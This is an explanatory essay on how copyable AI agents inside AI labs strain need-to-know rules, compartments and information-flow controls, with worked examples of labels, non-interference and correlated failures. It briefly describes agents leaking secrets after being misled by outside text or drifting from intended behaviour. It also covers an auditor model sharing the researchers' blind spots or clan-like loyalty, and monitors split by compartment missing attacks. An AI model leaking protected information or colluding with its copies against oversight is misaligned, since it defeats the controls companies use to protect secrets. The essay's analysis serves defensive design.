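# Copyable AI researchers and the control of secrets inside AI companies

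## What AI companies keep secret, and what copying a researcher means

Companies that develop large AI models keep much of their research secret, both from rivals and from most of their own employees. They follow an old practice of telling each employee little beyond what their work requires, so one careless or disloyal person can give away only a fraction of what the company knows. These companies now hand a good deal of their programming and research to AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as code, search and internal systems. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* described how Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models, was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A single trained model can run as thousands of agents at once, for every team in the company. Once it does, it is unclear whether restricting what each employee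 knows still protects much.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a training team of eight people has found that showing a model its training data in a particular order cuts the cost of training by a fifth, and has published nothing about it. A colleague who works on the company's speech product could use the method, but she is not on the project's access list and the team does not discuss it with her. Her group and the training team use the same AI agent. One morning the agent reads the training team's notes to repair a failed run, and that afternoon it helps the colleague work out why her own training runs cost so much.

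If the two teams shared a human assistant, the assistant would remember the notes, and keeping them secret would depend on the assistant's discretion. With the agent, secrecy depends mostly on how the company has built its systems. The afternoon's agent may have no trace of the notes, or it may have them word for word.

### What there is to protect

The recipe is an algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for techniques and know-how that make AI systems materially better. Some insights are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. For example, "Show the easy examples first and repeat the hardest tenth" would be one if it worked.

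Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are at the other extreme. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, about twenty billion times the size of a hundred-character recipe. Someone with the weight files and enough hardware can run the model without knowing how it was trained, while someone with only the recipe must still pay for a training run. The weights' size also makes their theft easier to detect, because a network administrator might notice two terabytes leaving the network but would not notice a sentence.

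Source code is smaller than the weights and mostly routine, but a team has to write its insights into the code to use them, so someone who reads the right forty lines learns the recipe too. Training data is bulky, like the weights, and part of its value lies in choices about what to leave out, which are themselves insights. Plans cover release dates, finances and purchases, and they lose their value as secrets over time. In late September 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reported figures from the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published its filing within a month, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes. A training recipe can stay valuable for much longer, or lose its value overnight if a rival finds it independently.

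A recent case illustrates how closely AI companies guard insights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered, as one might expect with secrets this small.

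### Where an agent's information sits

Loading the weights onto hardware and running them produces an instance, which is one running copy of the model with its own task. Each instance works from a context, the text and data that somebody gives it or that it gathers along the way. When the morning's agent opened the training team's notes, the notes entered its context. When an instance ends, its context is lost unless another system saves it. Reading alone doesn't change the weights. The comparison with a human assistant is most misleading here, because a person who reads the recipe at nine still knows it at two, but a new instance started at two normally doesn't.

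But agents that start from nothing every time are tiresome to work with, so developers add ways to carry information over. One is agent memory, which consists of notes or records saved outside the weights that later instances can read. If the morning's instance writes "data ordering cut costs by a fifth" in a notes file, and the afternoon's instance loads that file, the colleague may well get her answer.

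Retrieval can have the same result without involving an earlier instance. A search system looks up stored documents and places the relevant ones in an instance's context. If the index covers the training team's folder, a question about the cost of training would bring up the notes.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data, does change the weights. A company that fine-tunes its in-house model on internal documents may put the recipe into the weights, and every instance of that model then starts out with it, whichever team the instance serves. An engineer can empty a notes file or drop a folder from a search index in a minute, but a recipe in the weights is harder to remove because it is spread over many numbers, with no single entry to delete.

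### Starting, duplicating, passing on

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI engineers equal to its best people, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". The essay is about a future AI that can do basically anything a human can, and Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. His example illustrates what people have in mind when they talk about copying a researcher, but the word "copying" covers several acts that have very different effects on secrecy.

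A company that wants more AI workers loads the same weights on more hardware. Each new instance starts with an empty context and has only what training put into the weights. If the recipe is not in the weights, starting ten thousand new instances does not spread it.

Copying the weight file is routine inside the company, since every cluster that serves the model needs it. A thief who takes a copy out of the company can run instances that its access rules and logs don't cover. The copy includes anything added by fine-tuning, but not the notes file, the search index or the context of any running instance. If the model was never trained on the recipe, the stolen copy won't contain it, though the thief still gets a capable researcher that might rediscover it.

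An instance's context can also be passed on using only text, such as a summary, a log or a saved transcript. The recipient can be another instance, a rival's model or a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on one research problem and shared their findings through a common forum. Starting the agents did not transfer any findings between them; the forum did, as it was designed to.

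Reproducing a particular experienced researcher, as Patel envisions, requires both the model's weights and its accumulated context. He imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs what they have learned through written summaries, the models' internal representations or direct edits to the weights. He calls this merging, and it matters much more for secrecy than the number of copies. A company willing to give up the benefit of merging could run a very large number of instances and merge almost nothing.

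### The rules now under strain

Under the need-to-know rule, a person gets information only if a current task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. A new hire who must run the training code this week may see the training recipe, while a vice-president of sales may not. The rule has always had a weakness when applied to people, because they remember what they learned after they move to another project. An instance of a model often has exactly one task and loses its context afterwards, so the rule might fit instances better than employees. It fits badly if the company treats the whole model as one employee, because that employee would work for everybody and so need to know everything.

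A compartment applies the rule to a named body of information, which is open only to people on its access list. Managers decide once who belongs to a project, instead of deciding who can see each document. OpenAI, for example, grants access by project. Where software enforces compartments, data carries an access label that lists the compartments its content came from. Documents are easy to label, but it is less clear how to label a summary that an agent wrote after reading files from two compartments. The safe choice is to give the summary both labels, but then fewer people are allowed to read it than to read either of the original files.

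Insider risk is the chance that someone or something with legitimate access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. A familiar example is an engineer who sends files to a private account before joining a competitor. This is exfiltration, the removal of protected information from an organisation without permission. An employee who pastes code into the wrong chat window is also an insider risk. The definition includes AI agents because they have their own passwords and permissions. An agent can leak information because it makes a mistake, is misled by a stranger's text, or drifts from the behaviour its developers intended. Insider-risk programmes built for people look for grievances, debts or a resignation letter, which agents don't have. But a company can log everything an agent reads and does, which it could hardly do with its staff.

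These rules produce knowledge silos, where one team knows things that others don't. But many silos have nothing to do with security. Patel's essay points out that hiring and training hold firms back, and that people need years or even decades of teaching because nobody can copy information from one brain to another. The speech team in the example might not know the recipe simply because nobody had time to explain it. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's AI laboratory has moved away from separate teams for projects such as protein folding and nuclear fusion, and towards one general-purpose algorithm. Those divisions were based on specialist skill, so ending them does not lift any restriction on access to secrets.

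Agents are very good at breaking down accidental silos, which exist only because teaching is slow. An instance can read in seconds what a colleague would have needed a month to teach. A silo with an access list keeps agents out only if the list applies to them. The awkward cases are probably companies that relied on accidental silos without noticing, and never wrote a rule because slow teaching already limited how far knowledge spread. Such a company can lose a layer of protection without anyone deciding to remove it. It may also have more to lose than before, since Patel expects intellectual property to rise in value once any firm can run as much skilled labour as it can pay for.

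### How much of the work agents already do

Anthropic began publishing figures on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the parts that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform at any one time.

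The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic arrived at the 26%, up from below 1% in February. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each one on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the level just below full autonomy on that scale, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude was rating work done by other instances of Claude, which is a reason to treat 26% as an estimate. The method also illustrates, in a small way, the problem with silos, because a human auditor given the same assignment would have needed to see an unusually broad range of the company's research.

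The share is higher for code. LeMagIT, citing Anthropic's October securities filing, reported that Claude now writes 90% of its own code; The Next Web had put the figure at 80% in June. There is less evidence on how well Claude decides what to try next, which is a different skill from writing code. In an internal test on difficult decision points from real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

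Google DeepMind has been more reserved. Its October safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. But by the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu had also said on the laboratory's own podcast that agents there choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini and control part of the computing budget, though the laboratory has not disclosed how much.

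These statements can all be true, since automating many components does not necessarily speed up the whole by much. For secrecy, what the agents must read matters more than the overall speed-up. An agent that picks the next experiment needs the results of the previous ones, which are among the things a training team would most want to keep secret.

Whether copying ends internal secrecy is too vague a question to test, but the company with the eight-person team and the data-ordering recipe could test three narrower ones. The first is which secrets reach which copies. The recipe might be in the weights, in a shared notes file, in the search index, or only in the context of the instance that repaired the run. The second is who can extract the recipe, and whether that takes a clever attack or just an honest question like the colleague's about her costs. The third is how much a failure exposes.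 One copy might leak a single project's notes or everything the company has, and other instances running on the same weights might fail the same way if given the same text.

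## Theory: how access rules apply to a model that has learned secrets

To work out which secrets reach which copies of a model, a company needs a rule for tracing information through its systems. Computer scientists wrote such rules for the US Air Force in the 1970s, when people with different clearances were starting to share computers. The rules were meant for ordinary programs, but they depend only on what can influence what, so they also cover the training of a neural network, where they are stricter than most people would expect.

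### No reading up, no writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes a computer as a collection of subjects and objects. Objects are files, data and programs. Subjects are running programs, which act on behalf of users. Every subject and object has a level, such as secret or top secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, also called compartments. A compromise is any access without the right clearance or without a need to know.

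The rule against reading up lets a subject read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the object's. In lecture notes, Bellovin (2005) compares a secret clearance for submarines with a top secret clearance for planes. Neither is higher than the other, because neither covers the other's compartment.

The rule against writing down stops a program that is allowed to read a secret from putting it where others can find it. Bell (1974), in a later volume of the same series, explained why the rule must apply even to programs that would not misuse their access. A program with a secret file open for reading and an unclassified file open for writing might move information from the first to the second. The unclassified file's label would then be wrong, and because the system controls files by their labels, it would have lost control of the secret.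 The system therefore has to forbid this combination of accesses in advance.

Bell also added two refinements that matter for AI agents. A subject has a current level, which can be lower than its full clearance, so an engineer cleared for two compartments can open a session with access to just one. A subject is also exempt from the rule against writing down if someone has demonstrated that it will never mix information of different levels. Testing a language model on thousands of examples falls far short of demonstrating this.

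### Labels that only grow

Inside an AI company, levels matter less than compartments, since the training recipe and the hardware plans may be equally sensitive and still concern different people. A label can then simply be a set of compartments. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the algebra. Write L(x) for the label of x. Information may flow from x to y only if y's label includes everything in x's:

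L(x) ⊆ L(y)

Anything computed from several inputs gets all of their compartments:

L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a report that draws on the medical and financial records may go only to places that have both labels. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both. When labels are sets of compartments, that smallest label is the union of the two sets.

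A union never shrinks when something joins it, so labels accumulate as a program runs. Some of the systems that Denning surveyed never lowered a program's label. On Multics, an early operating system for many users, a label changed only by special privilege or when the system cleared or deleted the object, according to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*. But McLean (1987) pointed out that Bell and LaPadula's model as published does not ban changing labels, and that a model with an absolute ban would be too confining. So a label can be removed either by someone with the authority to lower it or by erasing what it is attached to.

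For Denning, information flows from a to b whenever a affects b, even if nothing is copied. Suppose b starts at one, and a program sets it to zero only if a is zero. Anyone who looks at b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if the program never wrote to b. Agents often pass on information this way. If an agent has read about the training team's failed experiments and leaves them out of another team's plan without saying why, it has passed on the results without quoting them.

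### The label on a trained model

Suppose a company trains a model on public text P and on the documents of two compartments, A and B. Training is a computation that turns these inputs into weights, so the weights get the union of the labels, and public text adds nothing:

L(weights) = L(P) ∪ L(documents in A) ∪ L(documents in B) = {A, B}

The model computes each answer from its weights and a question, so every answer also carries at least the label {A, B}. Under the rule against reading up, only people cleared for both compartments may read the answers. Someone cleared only for A may not use the model, even to ask about A or about public facts such as the capital of Peru.

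The label is an upper bound on what could have influenced an answer, so it is absurdly strict for most answers, which give away nothing. But models can memorise training text and repeat it, and nobody can look at the weights and list the questions that would bring it out. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from the user's side, that only people with access to the whole training set, if there are any, could safely use the model. Opening it to others is a declassification, which means deliberately letting more people see something.

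The standard they apply is non-interference. Let D be all the company's documents, U a user or group of users, and D_U the documents that everyone in U may see. A system f that answers a question x passes the test if, for any two document collections D and D′,

D_U = D′_U implies that f(x, D, U) and f(x, D′, U) have the same distribution.

Changing the documents a user can't see must not change the answers that user gets. The data-ordering recipe shows how a jointly trained model fails this requirement. If someone edits the training team's notes to say "hard examples first" and the company retrains the model, its weights change, and the answers that the colleague in speech gets about her costs may change too.

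Someone must therefore decide to release an answer before people outside both compartments can read it. Denning separated the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and releasing an answer requires the right to disseminate. A manager with access to both A and B could read and approve answers, but not ten thousand a day, so software could handle the routine cases. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) checks outgoing messages in code that the agent cannot influence. The check also receives a list of every record that might have shaped the message, which helps it catch paraphrases and coded references that a filter on the text alone would miss.

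A company might prefer to approve the whole model once. Differential privacy, a way of adding noise during training, gives that decision some mathematical backing. It guarantees that removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Wutschitz and colleagues accept that a company could treat such training as a declassification once it has settled on a value of ε. But the guarantee weakens when several people write about the same thing, so a secret that a whole team works on every day is about the worst case for this technique. With ε = 1, which is strict by the field's standards, the factor for one person is about 2.7. If all eight members of the training team have written about the recipe, their combined factor is e^8, or nearly 3,000. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information Flow Control in Machine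 Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that the noise also limits what everyone can get from the protected data, including the team that wrote it.

### Five compartments and 200 people

Imagine a company with five compartments: training methods, architecture, data, safety testing and hardware plans. Of its 200 staff, 90 hold one compartment, 60 hold two, 30 hold three, 14 hold four and six hold all five.

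If the company trains one model on everything, the strict rule allows only six people to use it. The other 194, including most of those who wrote the training documents, are locked out. The company will be tempted to open the model to everyone. Two hundred people and five compartments make 1,000 possible pairings of a person with a compartment, and the access lists allow 386 of them. Opening the model is a single decision that could expose secrets in the other 614 pairings.

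The company could instead train a model for every non-empty combination of compartments, which makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 models. Each person uses the one that exactly matches their access, so they can draw on everything they are allowed to see and nothing else. But each compartment's documents go into 16 of the 31 models, so withdrawing a single document properly means retraining 16 models. Ten compartments would need 1,023 models and twenty would need over a million, although the company can skip combinations that nobody holds, so 200 people would need at most 200 models. Training only five models, one per compartment, takes much less computing, but Tiwari and colleagues found that people with access to several compartments get better results from a system that uses all of them together. Their own design builds the separation between compartments into the weights.

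In the third design, the company keeps compartment documents out of training. A single clean model serves all 200 people, and a retrieval system places in each instance's context only documents that the user may see. Restricted text can reach the answer only through D_U, so the design satisfies non-interference. When someone changes teams, an administrator edits an access list, and the model doesn't need retraining. If two people share an instance, it may use only documents that both may see. For example, if one has access to the training methods and data compartments and the other to data and hardware, the instance can read only the data compartment.

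The clean model looks like the obvious choice, provided it is good enough at the work. Wutschitz and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by having it predict the abstracts of scientific papers. They treated each author as a user with access to their own papers, and scored the predictions by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On 50 papers from the publisher Elsevier, with the first tenth of each abstract supplied, the results were:

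| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Public model, no private documents | 10.6 |
| One model fine-tuned on all papers | 10.4 |
| Separate models fine-tuned on what each paper's authors could access | 8.50 |
| Public model with permitted papers in context | 8.42 |

The permitted papers included the article whose abstract the model was predicting, which makes the task easier than most real work. Without that article, retrieval on the full Elsevier set scored 9.71 against 10.9 for the public model, so it still helped, but less. Predicting an abstract is also very different from planning an experiment. The results make it plausible that a company can leave its secrets out of the weights without losing much, at least where the useful knowledge fits in a few documents.

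Even this model may not be clean. If the company used its data-ordering recipe to train the model, the recipe affected the weights. By Denning's definition, that is a flow from the training team's compartment, even if no document describing the recipe was in the training data. On a strict reading, every model that a company builds with secret methods carries the label of those methods, and the company partly declassifies them whenever it lets anyone else use the model. AI companies decide to do this every time they sell access to a model. The decision is probably reasonable, because recovering a recipe from a model's answers should be much harder than recovering a text that the model has memorised. But companies still have to judge what to release, because the labels don't determine it.

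### The four places a secret can sit

The three designs differ mainly in where they put the knowledge, and that determines how hard it is to take back.

| Place | Who can read it | Can the company delete it? | Do new instances inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Potentially anyone who can question the model or run a copy | Reliably only by retraining without it | Yes, all of them |
| Context | The instance, and anyone who sees its outputs or logs | Yes, by ending the instance | No |
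| Agent memory | Any instance or person with access to the notes | Yes, if someone finds every note that drew on it | Only if they load the notes |
| Retrieval index | Any instance whose user is on the document's access list | Yes, by removing the document and its index entries | No, each has to look it up |

The labelling problem also arises for an agent's context. In the basic scheme of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), each message that an agent reads adds its labels to the agent's context. Suppose an agent spends the morning on training methods and then opens one hardware file. After that, everything it writes carries both labels, even a spelling correction, and it is no longer allowed to save its work in the training team's own folder. An agent that runs long enough may end up with every label in the company, which would make the labels useless. *Agent Security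 is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion".

Researchers have proposed several repairs. Siddiqui and colleagues developed a method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer is about as useful and often has a smaller label. The method does not fully meet Denning's standard, because the choice of messages still depends on all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These would suit long documents better than recipes, since a recipe's whole secret can be a very small amount of information.

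Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent with a structured memory, in which stored results keep their labels when a later task reuses them. The agent's planner sees only a description of what is stored, and the agent retrieves the stored value, with its label, when the plan runs. On a benchmark of linked tasks, switching on the label checks cut the agent's usefulness score from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of that loss came from checks that stop untrustworthy data from steering important actions, so checks for secrecy alone would probably lower the score less.

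The retrieval index is the easiest of the four to control, but that control depends on correct labels. If the training team saves its recipe in a folder open to the whole company, the search system will return it to the speech team's agents even when it works as designed.

### When past access limits future access

Labels on documents cannot express every rule a company might want. Brewer and Nash (1989) formalised one such rule, which financial firms used for their analysts, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. An analyst may start with any oil company, but after seeing its inside information may not advise its competitors, though they may still advise a bank. The system groups companies into conflict-of-interest classes and keeps a table N with a row for each person and a column for each file. An entry becomes true when the person opens the file, and stays true. A person may open a new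 file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already seen, or to a class in which they have seen nothing.

Brewer and Nash also restrict writing, because an analyst could copy facts about Oil Company A into a bank's file, where a colleague who covers Oil Company B might read them. They forbid anyone who can read one company's undisguised information from writing to another's files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this lets people write to only one object, and only early on, and proposed a looser version. Brewer and Nash also argued that Bell and LaPadula's model couldn't represent their policy properly, because it doesn't record what people have read. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, responded with a way to enforce such walls using a lattice.

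An AI company could use a wall to protect its tests. An agent that has read the answers to a confidential exam for new models should not then choose those models' training data, even if each job is fine on its own. A wall could also separate two projects whose results reveal more together than separately, a familiar problem in government secrecy.

To apply the rule to agents, the company has to decide whose history counts. Brewer and Nash insist that the subject is the human user. If each combination of a user and a program counted separately, an analyst could read about both oil companies just by opening them in different programs. An employee could get around the rule in the same way with agents, by starting one instance for each side of the wall and reading both reports. Treating all instances of a model as one subject makes no sense either, because once one instance opened a company's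 file, no other instance could open files on that company's rivals, even if it had never seen the first file.

Brewer and Nash extended their model to allow an access only if the user may run the program, the user may open the file and the program may open the file. A company could likewise keep one access history for each employee and another for each model instance, and allow a request only if it passes the check against both. Many agents now take orders from other agents, with no employee directly involved. In those cases, it seems best to attach the history to whatever keeps the information, such as a shared notes file or the agent that collects the results.

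### An instance that can forget

Some people fear that copying will make internal secrecy collapse, because one model will soon know everything. The strongest reply starts from the table N, where a person's true entries have to stay true because nobody can make an analyst forget what they read about an oil company. Bell and LaPadula's rules don't control people's memories either. They stop a program from copying a secret into an open file, but a person who has read the secret can type it in at another terminal.

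A company can start an instance of a clean model in one compartment, give it only that compartment's documents, block it from writing anywhere else, and erase it when the job is done. The next instance is just as skilled but, unlike an employee who changes projects, retains nothing from the earlier job, so it can work in a different compartment or on the other side of a wall. Denning described the same idea for ordinary software in 1976. She wrote that the usual way to stop a service program from leaking a customer's secrets was to prevent it from keeping anything after it finished serving that customer.

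Erasure would make strict separation far easier than it is with people. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, so a firm advising five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. They also point out that when an analyst falls ill, the firm must check what a substitute has already seen before handing over the work. With a model, the firm could start a new instance instead. In the company of 200, a single expert who advised all five compartments would have to join the six people who know everything. Five instances of one clean model could give the same advice, each knowing only one compartment's secrets.

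So a company can copy its AI researchers and still maintain internal secrecy. But this depends on erasing what each instance learned, and the company has good reasons to keep much of that knowledge.

The most obvious things agents leave behind are the notes they write for their successors. If two compartments share a notes file, successive instances that keep no memories of their own can accumulate knowledge as one long-serving employee would. Labelled storage of the kind that Girrens and Wang built can prevent this, with some loss of usefulness, if the company gives each compartment its own store and accepts that lessons won't pass between them.

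Logs are harder to give up, because companies use them to notice when an agent misbehaves. A complete log contains every document that every instance has read. Under the union rule, the full log carries all five labels, so only six of the company's 200 people may read all of it. A monitoring model that reads all the logs has seen more secrets than any other instance. The company can split its logs and monitors by compartment, but it may then miss an attack that takes one small step in each.

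An instance's outputs have to outlast it, since they are the reason for running it. Code, reports and decisions keep their labels after the instance is gone, and the people who read them remember what they read. If the same manager reads the reports of five isolated instances, the information in those reports is no longer separate, because the manager knows all of it.

The greatest pressure on access rules comes from training. Tiwari and colleagues describe a company that wants to train a coding assistant on its own repositories, when each engineer may see only some of them. Training on all the code may reveal it to engineers who have no permission to read it, while training only on the code everybody can see makes the assistant worse. They argue that retrieval doesn't fully solve this problem, because long contexts are expensive, models often make poor use of the documents they retrieve,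 and fine-tuning is likely to work better when a model must learn from a lot of material or combine knowledge from several fields. They wrote in 2023, and models have since become much better at using long contexts. But research know-how is the kind of knowledge they describe, spread over thousands of documents and failed runs. A company whose agents do much of its research will also have an enormous stock of records of skilled work, and it would like to train its next model on them. If it does, that model's weights take on the access labels of every record used, and each new instance starts work already knowing what the erased instances had learned.

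## Theory: what copying does to an organisation and to who knows its secrets

A company that trained its next model on everything its agents had done would be well on the way to becoming the firm Dwarkesh Patel imagined in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Patel argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and too little about what a firm could do if it could copy its workers. He describes the firm in stages, each of which removes one reason people in a company don't know what their colleagues know.

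### Patel's firm, step by step

In Patel's account, all the copies of an AI engineer share the cost of teaching the first. If it costs $10 million to teach a model how the firm's systems work, and 10,000 copies use what it learned, that is $1,000 per copy. He thinks this makes it sensible to give the AIs "intimate knowledge of every system and codebase the company relies on".

This argument is convincing for skills, but for secrets it leaves out the risk of exposure. Every additional team whose agents know the data-ordering recipe is another place where somebody could get it out of them. So a company has good reason to teach every copy to program well, but much less reason to teach them all the recipe.

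Patel then turns from individuals to whole teams. A firm can assign copies of a small team that works unusually well together to a thousand projects. But part of what makes a team good is its shared history, such as which ideas it has already tried, and copying that history also copies the original project's secrets a thousand times. One of Patel's examples is the "Traitorous Eight", engineers who got that name by leaving William Shockley's laboratory together in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. They took what they knew with them, which makes the example an awkward one for a company that wants to keep its secrets.

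Patel's account of management has the largest consequences for secrecy. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an "AI Sundar" that can review every change to the code. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", absorbs what the copies learn, much as Tesla's self-driving software learns from millions of cars. Human managers leave most secrets out of their reports because reports are short. Mega-Sundar would read everything, so under the labelling rules hardly any employee could see its answers without special approval.

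Knowledge also has to pass from the central AI back to the copies, and Patel's case for sharing is weaker in this direction. He expects the specialised copies to differ in skill but to have many facts in common, because facts take so little storage. He notes that Llama-7B, a small language model, already contains more facts about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows. But those facts are public, and storage was not the reason the recipe was kept from the speech team. A firm could accept all of Patel's economic argument and still give each copy far less information than the central AI has.

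Even the essay's collaborators have doubts about centralisation. Ege Erdil told Patel on his podcast that central planning would probably not be optimal, though he didn't think anyone had worked the question through. Tamay Besiroglu added that as planners get better at handling information, the economy they plan also becomes more complex. Patel illustrated this by saying that today's Apple might manage the economy of ancient Uruk but couldn't manage today's world economy. Similarly, an AI that could absorb everything happening at Google now might not keep up with a Google that employed a million AI engineers, so some knowledge would stay local because reading it all would take too many resources.

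### What a silo costs once teaching is free

One way to sort a company's silos is to ask whether the company would still withhold the information if sharing took no time. It would tell everyone how to restart a stuck training run, so that silo would disappear. It would still withhold the answers to a confidential exam from the people preparing a model for that exam. It would probably still withhold the recipe, but that depends on the numbers.

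Suppose the recipe would save the speech team $2 million a year, but explaining it would take $1.5 million of the training team's time. Sharing it would also add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a leak that would cost $200 million, an expected loss of $1 million. With human teachers, the company would gain only $0.5 million from sharing, so it should keep the silo. If agents do the teaching for almost nothing, the gain rises to about $2 million and the company should share. If a leak would cost $2 billion, the expected loss is $10 million and the company should keep the silo in both cases. These invented figures show how a drop in the cost of teaching can make a restriction no longer worthwhile, even if the danger of a leak hasn't changed.

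In *The Rise of Transparency*, Allen Pike (2026) expects this to push companies towards openness. He argues that companies such as Apple could manage with need-to-know rules partly because employees at open companies had too many documents to read anyway. Agents can read those documents. A developer stuck on a software upgrade could learn that another team had just solved the problem, and when executives revise the strategy, everyone's agents could start using the new version at once. Pike's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and his company makes an AI meeting tool that works better when people share more.

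He also reports that employees using AI search have found pay data that nobody had locked away, and that support agents have given customers information that was true but caused problems. In his examples, the benefits come mainly from mundane documents and the harm from a small number of sensitive ones. That suggests a company could open up most of its documents and guard the rest more tightly than before. The hard part for an AI developer would be identifying the sensitive ones, since one line in a mundane bug report can contain the recipe.

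### Workers copied with their memories

Patel's workers are descendants of today's language models. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) had already analysed workers copied from people. His "ems" are computer emulations of particular human brains. A new em has all the memories of the original, including any secrets. Ems fear mind-theft partly because it would expose what they know. A fresh instance of a language model is safer in this respect, unless its developer has trained the secrets into the weights.

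Hanson also expects copies of the same person, who together form a clan, to trust each other more than families or identical twins do now. That could help a firm whose staff all came from one clan. But each clan's members would work for many firms, and Hanson expects their nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today and to make expert advice less reliable. An AI company faces a similar problem if it uses one model both to do research and to check the research agents for misconduct, since the auditor and the researchers are in effect members of the same clan.

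Only part of this carries over to language models. Ems are loyal to their clans because they have human minds, whereas a language model may not care about its copies at all. Even without loyalty, an auditor running on the same model as the researcher could miss what the researcher does wrong because both have the same blind spot.

Hanson expects most em work to be done by "spurs", copies that end or retire after a short task. He estimates that they cost a half to a third as much as longer-lived workers, but the employer loses whatever they would have learned from the task. A company that erases AI instances after a task gives up the same benefit. Hanson also says that archived copies could help a court establish what an em knew and intended. A company investigating a leak could use saved transcripts in a similar way, but it has no such record of an employee's memory.

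### When copies fail together

Erdil sees a great advantage in AI's ability to learn something once, in a single huge training run, and then be deployed everywhere, while every human has to start from scratch. But every copy also inherits any weakness left by that training run. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, discusses copies spread through a company as an insider threat.

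To see how much this matters, imagine ten human teams, each with a 5% chance of leaking its secrets in a given year. If the teams are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The chance that all ten leak is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If ten copies of a model replace the teams, and the model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy leak, the chance of at least one leak falls to 5%, but the chance that all ten leak rises to 5%.

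An average of 0.5 teams leak per year in both cases, so whether the copies are worse depends on what each team knows. If all ten teams know the same recipe, a single leak gives it away, and the company is much safer with copies. Its chance of losing the recipe in a year is 5%, compared with 40% for human teams. If each team knows a different part of the research programme and a rival needs most of the parts to catch up, the company is almost perfectly safe with human teams but not with copies. Dividing knowledge among agents therefore protects a company much less than dividing it among people, unless the company also makes the agents fail independently.

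Different contexts help to some extent, because a flaw may appear only when a copy reads a certain kind of text, and not every copy will. The table keeps each copy's overall chance of leaking at 5% but varies how likely the flaw is and how often a copy's context triggers it.

| Chance that the shared flaw exists | Chance that a copy's context triggers it | At least one leaks | Half or more leak | All ten leak |
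|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6.25% | 80% | 6% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 0.08% | almost never |
| No shared flaw, ten independent teams | – | 40% | 0.006% | almost never |

Total failure quickly becomes unlikely as the copies' contexts become more varied. But the chance of losing at least half the secrets barely changes until the trigger is rare, and half might be enough for a rival.

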